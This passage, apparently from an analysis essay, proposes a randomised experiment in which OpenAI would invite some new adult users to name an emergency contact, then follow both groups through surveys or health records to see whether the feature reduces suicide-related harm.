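The first of these would test the claim about uptake directly, and OpenAI could calculate it from data it already holds. Showing that the feature prevents harm would take an experiment that invites people at random, as it would for a gambling register. OpenAI could ask a random half of new adult users to name a contact when they sign up, and leave the other half to find the feature in the settings. With a billion weekly users, it could recruit enough people even if few accepted.

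Measuring what happened to them would be difficult. OpenAI can see whether someone stops writing about suicide, but not whether they recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. Researchers would have to follow up volunteers from both groups through surveys or, with their permission, health records. If most of the flagged adults had an active contact, and the group that received the invitation came to clearly less harm, the prediction from the gambling evidence would be wrong.
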